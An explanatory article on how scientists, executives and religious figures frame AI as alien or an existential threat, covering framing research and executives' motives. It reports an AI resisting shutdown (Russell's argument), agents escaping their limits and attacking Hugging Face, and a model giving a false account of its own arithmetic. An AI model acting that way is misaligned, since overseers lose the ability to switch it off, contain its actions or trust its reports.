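# Warnings from technology and religious leaders that AI is an alien or existential threat, and their effect on policy debate

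## What does it mean to frame AI as an alien or as a threat to human existence?

Since 2014, well-known people have publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming something like an alien mind, or that it could end the human race. Some were scientists, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking. Others run technology companies, write best-selling books or lead religious communities. The scientists speak of extinction, while the religious leaders sometimes speak of idols. Critics reply that this language misdescribes software, and that it frightens people, flatters the companies that build AI, or draws attention away from harms that AI already does. Both sides assume that the wording matters, because people who think of AI as an invader will want different laws from people who think of it as a tool.

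The public figures in this debate are scientists with a following outside their own field, executives, authors and clergy. They all have an audience, but not all are experts in AI. Hawking studied black holes, while Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the neural networks on which today's systems run. Elected politicians are mostly the people these figures hope to persuade.

### The vocabulary of the warnings

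*Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess.

An *existential risk* is a danger that could kill all humans or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The definition includes a future in which people survive but can never again run their own affairs.

*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. It is hard partly because engineers train modern systems by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. A system can learn to earn the reward without learning what its makers wanted. *AI safety research* is the wider field of technical and policy work on preventing serious harm from AI, including alignment, testing and monitoring.

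### Unlike us, out of control, the end of us

Speakers often conflate the claims that AI is unlike us, that it may escape our control, and that it may end humanity. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a catalogue of 55 analogies for AI, has separate entries for AI as an alien, as a usurper of human decisions and as a driver of existential risk. It is right to separate them, because a person can hold any of these views without the others.

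Calling AI alien is different from calling it a threat to human existence. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, proposed in 2015 that people think of AIs as artificial aliens. He saw their strangeness as an advantage, because minds that work differently from ours might solve problems that ours cannot. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to take over from humans, but in *Mind Children* (1988) he described them as humanity's offspring rather than as strangers, and he looked forward to their inheritance. An AI system also wouldn't have to be strange or disobedient to contribute to human extinction. For example, it could follow a terrorist group's instructions to design a pathogen.

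The argument that AI will cause human extinction because it is unlike us also assumes that its goals conflict with human survival, that it can act on them, and that nobody will stop it in time. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For example, if researchers show that a language model does arithmetic in a way no human would, they support the claim that AI is unlike us but add little to the case that it will cause extinction.

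The remedies also differ. Someone worried about a system that resists correction will want tests and a reliable way to shut it down, while someone worried about the terrorist group will care more about who has access.

### Warnings before 2014

These worries are about as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage people should expect them to take control, though he did not predict that they would kill people. He cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would supplant them.

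Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to what researchers now call the alignment problem. Writing in *Science* in 1960, he argued that if people start a machine they cannot easily interrupt, they should be sure the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He drew on stories of magic, such as the sorcerer's apprentice, and expected disaster wherever people coupled "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" in pursuit of a common goal. This was an early, modest form of the alien theme. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, objected in the same journal that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own.

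In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, made the argument that later writers have relied on most. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that outdid any human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. By 1998, according to the writer James Barrat, Good suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction".

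The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about the subject in *Wired* in 2000 and called for giving up some lines of research altogether. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its academic definition.

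The audience grew much larger in 2014. In May Hawking and three other scientists published a newspaper article that compared the world's calm about AI to shrugging at news that aliens were coming. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and in October Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, compared building AI to summoning a demon. By the end of the year Hawking had said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, set that sentence beside Hawking's 2010 warning that a more advanced alien civilisation would probably destroy us. The pairing is natural, but Hawking's sentence about AI claims only that it could cause our extinction, which would be just as alarming if the machines were exactly like us.

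### Frames, cues and agendas

A speaker who calls AI an alien is *framing* it, which means presenting it so that some features stand out. Under the standard definition, from the communication scholar Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. His example was American news during the cold war, which presented foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. Entman argued that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes, since readers cannot easily weigh an interpretation they never meet.

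Musk's demon fits the scheme well. The problem is a power that its summoner cannot command, the cause is the summoner, the judgement is that he is a fool, and the remedy is to leave the thing where it was. Someone who calls AI a power tool picks out careless users instead, and the natural remedy becomes a safety standard. Both of these frames are *analogies*, comparisons with something familiar from which people draw conclusions about something less familiar. (Linguists separate analogy from metaphor, but nothing in this debate turns on the difference.)

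The effect of a warning also depends on who gives it. An *elite cue* is a signal from a prominent or trusted figure that people use as a shortcut to form an opinion on a matter they know little about. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, tested when these cues work by running nine survey experiments on subjects such as climate change and the rise of China. Each experiment attributed the same expert view to unaffiliated, Republican or Democratic experts. When many people did not yet share the expert view and the parties were not far apart, any of these experts could change opinions, even those from the opposing party. On subjects that already divided the parties, people resisted the unaffiliated experts.

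Guisinger and Saunders deliberately chose questions on which experts largely agreed, but experts disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. AI may therefore not belong with the subjects on which opinion is easier to move, even though it is new and technical.

Cues can also come from people outside politics. In Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, the political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff argue that cues persuade most when people trust the source, which means a trusted physicist or priest could also be persuasive. People rarely know much about a policy, but Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, found that when they do know something about it, that knowledge sways them at least as much as cues from their party's leaders.

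*Agenda-setting* is influence over which issues people think about, rather than what they conclude. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the idea in a 1972 article, after asking 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what most concerned them during the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' priorities matched those of the news media. Later researchers also studied which attributes of an issue the media make prominent. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) observe in *Agenda-Setting Research* that this brought the work close to the study of framing. The distinction between what people think about and what they conclude is still useful for AI, because a reader may finish a report of Hawking's warning convinced that he was wrong and still rank AI higher among the issues a government should deal with.

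### The beast and the virus

The best-known test of how much a comparison can do by itself, *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), is about crime rather than computers. In it, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in its neighbourhoods, and half that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing its neighbourhoods. In both versions, crimes rose from 46,177 in 2004 to more than 55,000 in 2007, and murders rose from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and reform (finding root causes, better schools, less poverty).

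Of those who had read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, nearly everyone pointed to the statistics, and only 15 students, or 3%, named the metaphor.

Four further experiments, run online, narrowed down the cause. Changing a single word at the start of the report produced a gap, 71% to 54%. Asking people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" beforehand, and then leaving the word out of the report, had no effect, so thinking of the word was not enough. In the fourth experiment, people chose what to investigate before advising the city, and 40% of the beast readers picked the police or the prisons, against 22% of the virus readers. In the fifth, the researchers moved the metaphor to the last sentence, and the difference disappeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that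 an early metaphor shapes how people take in what follows. They also noted that when the metaphor had an effect, the gap was larger than the roughly eight-point gap between Republicans and others.

That is an impressive result for one word, but people who cite it tend to forget that most of the virus readers also wanted enforcement. The metaphor changed only the size of the majority that favored it.

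Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the effect again when people chose from a list of policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original design had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast, the virus or both had shifted opinion. They added one ("Crime is a problem"), and in two of their four experiments they also asked for people's views before the reading. The samples were 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people, the last large enough to detect a small effect. The metaphor made no difference in any of the four experiments, but reading about crime increased support for enforcement whatever crime was compared to. On a scale from 0 (all reform) to 2 (all enforcement), the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among Dutch readers and from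 0.75 to 1.15 among Americans. If the same is true of AI, an article about its dangers might move readers about equally whether the writer compared AI to an alien, a demon or nothing at all.

The original pair, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They traced the failure to one item on the list, neighbourhood watch schemes, which people had rated as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform by 2014. Once they recoded that answer, they found a gap of about five points in both the critics' largest experiment and a new one of their own. Recoding after the results are in is weak evidence, even with a reasonable case for it. A further experiment is more persuasive because it dropped the disputed item and offered 521 people a plain choice between street patrols and education. Among the beast readers, 61.0% chose patrols,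 compared with 53.4% of the virus readers. That gap only just passed the usual test of statistical significance and is less than half the size of the original one.

In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) reported a successful replication with 115 people, but only after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. Under the original coding, their result was not significant.

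In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) pooled 91 studies with 34,783 participants, which gives a steadier picture than any single study. They left out the 2011 experiments because those had no neutral version. On average, metaphorical messages moved people by 0.11 standard deviations more than literal ones. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who received the metaphorical message would lean further in its direction about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

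Metaphorical wording alone had an effect size of only 0.04. The effect size was 0.22 for messages organised around a metaphorical idea, such as election coverage that treats politics as a contest of strategy, but these messages often differ from their literal counterparts in content as well as imagery. Effects were larger on beliefs, a category that includes how threatening people think something is, than on attitudes such as support for a policy. Brugman and colleagues found no reliable effect on what people intended to do.

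A single "alien" in a headline probably has very little effect, and a book or sermon built entirely on the comparison may have somewhat more. Even then, the audience will have heard other people call AI a tool or a glorified autocomplete. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) examined 138 experiments on political framing of every kind, metaphorical or not. It found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, almost none on behaviour, and only small effects in the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames.

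## What does the comparison with aliens claim, and does it hold?

Comparisons of AI to aliens differ in whether the aliens are still on their way, have already landed or are being built by people. Each version implies something different about how much time there is to prepare, who is responsible and what anyone could do.

### Aliens on their way

In 2014, Hawking wrote a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The four scientists asked how people would respond if a superior alien civilisation sent the message "We'll arrive in a few decades". People would probably not answer "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", but the scientists thought the world was treating AI more or less this way. Russell retold the story in his book *Human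 Compatible* (2019), where the aliens email the United Nations thirty to fifty years before arriving and get an out-of-office reply.

Readers can easily take the story to mean that AI is hostile. In fact it is an argument about preparation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If people learned that a far more capable civilisation would arrive within decades, they should start preparing at once, even if they did not know whether it was friendly.
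2. They should do so because the visitors are likely to come, may be impossible to control and could bring either great benefits or disaster, and because preparing takes a long time.
3. All of this is also true of AI that outdoes humans.
4. Hardly anyone is preparing for such AI.
5. Therefore people should start preparing for it now.

To support the third premise, the four scientists argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and they cited Good's idea that machines could keep improving their own design. They thought AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, but that its long-term effects would depend on whether anyone could control it at all. They wanted more research but did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

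The third premise is also the easiest to attack. People who received a message from space would know that somebody was coming and roughly when, but in 2014 nobody had that kind of notice about superhuman AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, that the right time to start work depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger comes. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought a closer Mars analogy would be a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe.

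Russell's asteroid comparison supports the same conclusion as the alien comparison, although an asteroid has no mind. The 2014 argument therefore works whether or not AI resembles an alien. The alien comparison adds the possibility that the newcomer will outwit the people preparing for it, or that it will turn out to be a blessing.

The fourth premise is less accurate than it was. The 2014 article named only four non-profit institutes doing serious work on the problem. One of them, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024, but by then AI companies and several governments employed their own safety researchers. The complaint now is that too little of this work is being done. In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, Geoffrey Hinton told Kennedy (2026) that people were "not putting nearly enough effort" into working out how to share the planet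 with a superintelligent AI.

### Aliens who have already landed

As he left Google in May 2023, Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that it was as if aliens had landed and people "haven't quite realised it yet because they speak very good English". The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, another pioneer of neural networks, wrote the same year that it was as if a space alien had suddenly appeared and could talk to us in an eerily human way.

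In this version, fluent language hides how different AI is from people. Hinton contrasted digital systems with the human brain, which runs on about 30 watts, has about 100 trillion connections and can pass on what it knows only slowly, by talking or writing. Digital systems use far more energy, but thousands of copies of one system can share whatever any of them learns. If a computer fails, someone can load the stored knowledge onto another, so the system doesn't die as a person does.

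A cartoon that spread online from the end of 2022 makes a similar point. It shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a smiley-face mask. The monster stands for the system that engineers train on vast amounts of text, and the mask for the further training that makes it polite. The image is more apt than it first appears, because Lovecraft's shoggoths were servants made by an older alien race, rather than visitors, and they rebelled.

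If the aliens have already landed, it is too late to prepare for their arrival. In 2023, Hinton had few suggestions for what to do instead. He saw no chance of a pause in development because he thought China would carry on if the West stopped.

### Aliens, demons and immigrants of our own making

In *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2023) described systems such as GPT-4 as "inhuman intelligence" that people had trained to sound human. He joked that we were building the aliens to spare them the long journey.

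Hinton has since moved to this version. His public interview in July 2025 and his lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2026 were both titled "Are we creating alien beings?" Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises the interview, and MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) reports on the lecture. By October he was asserting it. Constantin's *'We're creating alien beings'* (2026) quotes him telling the *Guardian* that "we're creating alien beings" and have only "a couple of years to adapt to that".

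If people are creating the aliens, they are responsible for them and can make them differently, which they could not do with an alien fleet already on its way. In August 2025 Hinton proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI. He had told Lazarus that a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. In the 2025 interview he also compared today's AI to a cute tiger cub. That comparison fits better here because the owner of a cub still has time to decide whether to keep it.

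The demon in Musk's October 2014 remark also needs a human to bring it into the world. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the remark in full. After saying that "we're summoning the demon", Musk described the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. "Doesn't work out," he added. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) covered Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon spoke of an alien species rather than a demon.

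The substitution matters because a demon is evil by definition, while an alien may be kind, hostile or indifferent. Calling AI a demon therefore assumes that it is evil, which a sceptic would dispute. The image also fits badly with what Musk recommended in the same remarks. He asked for regulatory oversight, perhaps at both the national and the international level, rather than the ban he would have asked for if he had meant the image literally.

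Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, has compared AI to aliens in two further ways. *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he told a London audience in September 2023 that people would be terrified to hear that an alien species would arrive in five years and might cure cancer but would take control of the world from them. He said this was the real situation, except that the threat was "coming from California". He also called AI an alien intelligence because it is not organic, so biology does not limit its creativity as it limits ours. He wanted governments to deny bots freedom of speech, stop AI from passing itself off as human, and tax large investments in AI to pay for regulation.

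At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari changed the comparison from aliens to immigrants. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told leaders to expect millions of AI immigrants, which would travel at the speed of light without visas. Some would be useful as doctors, teachers and even border guards. But AI immigrants would also take jobs, change the local culture and stay loyal to a company or government abroad, most probably in the United States or China. Harari said he was not sure these familiar complaints were true of all human immigrants, but they would definitely be true of AI.

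Harari then asked the leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, a question Pope Leo XIV has also addressed. A legal person can own property and go to court. Companies have this status in many countries, as do rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India, but humans make the decisions for all of them. An AI could manage a bank account or file a lawsuit itself. Harari warned that in ten years it would be too late for the leaders to decide, because somebody else would already have done so.

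Comparing AI to immigrants is more useful to a legislator than comparing it to aliens, because it presents a danger to the whole species as a decision that one parliament could make. But the comparison is less convincing. Immigrants are people with rights and loyalties of their own, whereas Harari is worried about the disloyalty of a foreign company's product, and governments already have rules for foreign products. He also uses complaints about human immigrants to strengthen his warning while doubting that those complaints are fair.

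| Version | Time to prepare | Who is responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens on their way (2014) | Decades | Nobody for the arrival, everybody for being unready | Start research now |
| Aliens who have landed (Hinton, 2023) | None | Nobody | Recognise what they are |
| Aliens that people create (Hinton, 2025–26) | "A couple of years" in October 2026 | The makers | Make them differently, or more slowly |
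| Summoned demon (Musk, 2014) | Until someone summons it | The summoner | Leave it alone, though Musk asked for oversight |
| Alien species from California (Harari, 2023) | Perhaps five to thirty years | Technology companies | Restrict bots and tax investment |
| AI immigrants (Harari, 2026) | Less than ten years | Governments that admit them | Decide on legal personhood |

Harari and Hinton both call AI alien, but they disagree about what kind of alien it is. Harari said at Davos that there was "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything" and that they have no minds. He finds AI strange because it is intelligent without feeling anything. Hinton, in *Living with Alien Beings*, the summary of a talk at MIT, dismisses as crazy the idea that AIs cannot have subjective experience, emotions or genuine desires. He thinks that AI may feel things and that most people have failed to notice.

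### How unfamiliar are the inner workings?

An alien's mind would be hard to understand, and so is a language model. Its training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, and nobody chooses what each one does. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work that out afterwards.

Their findings are sometimes very odd. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children are taught to do. This is good evidence for Hinton's point about good English, because the model gave a human explanation for a method that was not human. But it also shows that researchers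 could look inside the model and detect the mismatch.

Finding one mismatch falls far short of understanding the whole system. A researcher may know how a model adds two numbers and still be unable to predict what it would do in an untested situation. In this respect AI is partly alien. But it is far easier to study than a visitor from space would be, because its makers can record every number inside it, change some of them and run the same conversation again.

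### Is it superior, and what does it want?

In the 2014 story the aliens are clearly superior, because they can cross interstellar space and we can't. The superiority of AI is harder to define. Kevin Kelly, who welcomed AIs as artificial aliens, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" therefore means nothing. Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. This is a good reply, because an AI could take control from people by surpassing them only in the abilities that decide who is in control.

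The comparison is weaker on aims, because real aliens would bring purposes formed elsewhere, while AI systems get theirs from people, although the process is unreliable. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton saying in September 2026 that AI systems' main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them" and that our well-being comes second. This describes a servant who takes orders too literally. Hinton had used an older image of such a servant in 2023, when he compared a clever household robot to the sorcerer's apprentice, as Wiener had compared machines in 1960.

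Russell similarly argues that people cannot state everything they care about, so a powerful machine that pursues a fixed objective will damage whatever they left out. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would surely understand that it was causing people problems. Russell agreed that it might understand this, but said it would have no reason to care, because the problems would not be part of its objective.

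AI models also differ from aliens in that they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and pick up human concepts from it, including ideas of harm and fairness. A critic can reasonably say that such a system is more like a strange relative than an alien. Defenders of the alien comparison can reply, as Russell did to Brooks, that knowing what people value is different from valuing it. Which side is right depends on what training does to a system's motives, and neither comparison can settle that.

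The comparison with aliens can bring in assumptions that nobody has argued for. Ferguson goes from GPT-4 to Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilisations compete for a fixed amount of matter and cannot trust one another, so each must destroy the others first. He applies this lesson to AI and says the aliens will have to destroy us unless we are quick to destroy them. Nothing he reports about GPT-4 supports this. Later in the same essay he describes a danger he takes more seriously, that people will use language models to deceive one another until societies break down. Because people cause the harm in that scenario, the remedy would have to deal with them rather than with aliens.

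### Can people stop it?

The largest difference between the two cases is that people could decide not to build superintelligent AI, but could not stop aliens who were already on their way. Anyone who treats superintelligence as an arrival leaves out that choice. Defenders of the comparison reply that the choice isn't a practical one while companies and countries race each other. They may be right, but that obstacle is political, and people have changed their politics before.

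Russell argues that a superintelligent machine that was already running would expect any attempt to switch it off and prevent it. Even without a fear of death, it would work out that it could not achieve its objective while switched off. When Lazarus asked about pulling the plug, Hinton answered with a line adapted from HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to obey.

Russell and Hinton made both arguments about machines much more capable than any that existed at the time. By October 2026, however, there had been a real case of lost control. Constantin notes that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped the limits OpenAI set for them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The escape shows that a company can get its safeguards wrong, and that the claim "we can always stop it" depends on how good those safeguards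 are, but it does not show that a system can permanently resist being switched off.

### Critics who prefer another picture

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to how people choose such metaphors. In *The Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2024), she lists Sejnowski's space alien alongside other metaphors such as the role player, the parrot and "autocomplete on steroids". She argues that many common metaphors treat a language model as an individual mind, and that this affects how far people trust it and how they think the law should treat it. In copyright disputes, for example, AI companies defend training a model on books by comparing it to a person reading and learning from them. Someone who thinks of the model as a store of other people's text will find that defence much weaker.

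A defender of the alien metaphor could accept nearly all of this and reply that "tool" and "parrot" are metaphors too, so the question is which one leads to fewer mistakes. Comparing AI to an alien at least discourages people from assuming that a machine is like them. When a person passes a law exam, we can infer a lot about what else they can do, and Mitchell herself has warned that the same inference may fail for a machine. But this defence supports only the claim that AI is unlike us, and people usually mention aliens to suggest that AI will take over.

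*Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), also in *Science*, compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that other people have gathered. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue in the paper that large models are better understood this way than as intelligent agents. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail, and a language model does something similar with text. On this view, people should ask who gains and loses power when such a technology spreads, and what institutions they need to keep it in check, as editors and libel laws did for print.

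Farrell and Shalizi had already made a similar argument about the shoggoth in a 2023 essay for *The Economist*. They argued that markets and bureaucracies are also vast, impersonal and indifferent to individuals, so people have lived among such monsters for centuries.

The obvious reply is that a library does nothing until somebody opens a book. At Davos, Harari contrasted an ordinary knife, whose owner decides whether to cut salad or commit murder, with AI, which he called a knife that can decide for itself. The cultural picture fits a question-answering model better than an agent that works alone for hours, and agents have become much more common since 2025. A defender of the alien comparison can add that markets and bureaucracies have sometimes done terrible damage with nobody in control, so the precedent is not very comforting. Still, the four are right that a company chose to release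 each agent and that some people profit from it, which talk of aliens makes easy to forget.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the alien picture most directly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) criticises both hopeful and fearful visions of AI for treating it as something like a separate species. They compare it instead to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that a technology can change nearly everything, as electricity did, but takes decades to do so. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need a similar period of adjustment for AI. That would leave time for ordinary remedies such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system is allowed to do. They would rather make society resilient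 to failures than restrict powerful AI to a few trusted parties.

Defenders of the alien comparison reply that AI, unlike electricity, could help to design better versions of itself. Harari told his London audience that AI was still an amoeba but might become a *Tyrannosaurus rex* within ten or twenty years, and Hinton suggested to Kennedy that AI was close to being able to develop its own successors. Slow adoption also gives little protection against an accident inside a laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could do so without industry first reorganising around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this was a security failure, and that engineers know a great deal about preventing such failures.

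The two sides are closer than their metaphors suggest. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three forecasters who expect superintelligence soon. All five agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could do almost everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it came in the near future. They still disagreed about how soon anyone would build one.

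## Why do people who build AI warn that it could destroy humanity?

Some of the starkest warnings about AI come from people who sell it. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the rival system Claude. Both men signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and both companies have kept building more powerful models. Executives in other industries rarely describe their own products this way, so many people suspect another motive.

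There are five main explanations. Several could be true at once, even of the same person, but each leads us to expect different behaviour.

| Explanation | What executives should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Voice the fear before they can profit from it, and sometimes pay a price for it |
| A race that no company can leave alone | Keep building, but ask for limits that bind everyone |
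| Publicity | Stress dangers that make the product sound powerful, and avoid admissions that make the company look bad |
| Rules that burden rivals | Support expensive rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot |
| Protection from later blame | Put warnings on record and ask for limits on their legal liability |

Any explanation also has to account for executives who dismiss the warnings. The best known is Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, designs most of the chips that AI systems run on.

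### Belief before profit

In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and ChatGPT would not be released for more than seven years. The post is good evidence that he did not invent the fear to sell a chatbot. He still had some self-interest, because he co-founded OpenAI that December, and the danger of AI was part of the case he and his co-founders made to donors and researchers.

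Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-wrote that year, covers accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, and sets extreme scenarios aside. The paper supports his claim to have cared about safety early on, but it doesn't show that he already feared extinction.

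Some people have also left good jobs over the issue. Hinton was 75 when he resigned from Google, so he was risking little of his career. Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said he was leaving the industry.

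The motives behind the departure that created Anthropic are harder to judge. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven employees left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some former colleagues also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. The seven took a risk, but their company is now worth about a trillion dollars, so in hindsight the move was not a sacrifice.

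Evan Hubinger, who remains at Anthropic as its head of alignment science, responded to Coxon's resignation by writing on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it.

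This is strong evidence of sincere belief. A company that wanted to sound powerful might advertise a dangerous product, but it would be unlikely to advertise having no plan to control it. The statement was probably easier for Hubinger to make than for someone at another company, because Anthropic's staff have always talked openly about risk. Hubinger's estimate could also be sincere and still wrong, since it was a personal judgement and there are no past extinctions by AI to check it against.

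### Why keep building it?

If Hubinger means what he says, both his decision to stay and Anthropic's decision to continue need explaining. The usual explanation is competition. Stanciuc describes a trap in which everyone seems to believe the risk is real, but nobody thinks they can stop alone, because whoever worries least would take the lead.

Altman reasoned this way before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through their later legal dispute, he wrote that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon seven months before that email. He went on to co-found OpenAI and later started his own AI company.

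Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, illustrated the argument with numbers in a response to StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In his example, a company thinks that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. Dropping out would then double the chance of disaster, from 20% to 40%, so the company could be horrified by the risk and still carry on.

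The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the 60%, and every company can assign its rivals a low number. If three companies each trust themselves most, all three will keep going, and each will believe it is making the world safer. The calculation also assumes that a company's presence does not speed up the others. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks the benefits outweigh this because competitors copy good safety practices, an effect he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that competitors also copy the race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic's practices are nowhere near safe enough to make up for it.

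Executives who feel trapped in a race should welcome limits that apply to everyone, and some say they do. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman and Musk quickly backed him, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did so more cautiously. But a company interested only in money would also keep building and could use the race as its excuse, so what companies ask lawmakers for is a better guide to their motives.

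### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an odd alliance behind American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because they removed legal competition for a day.

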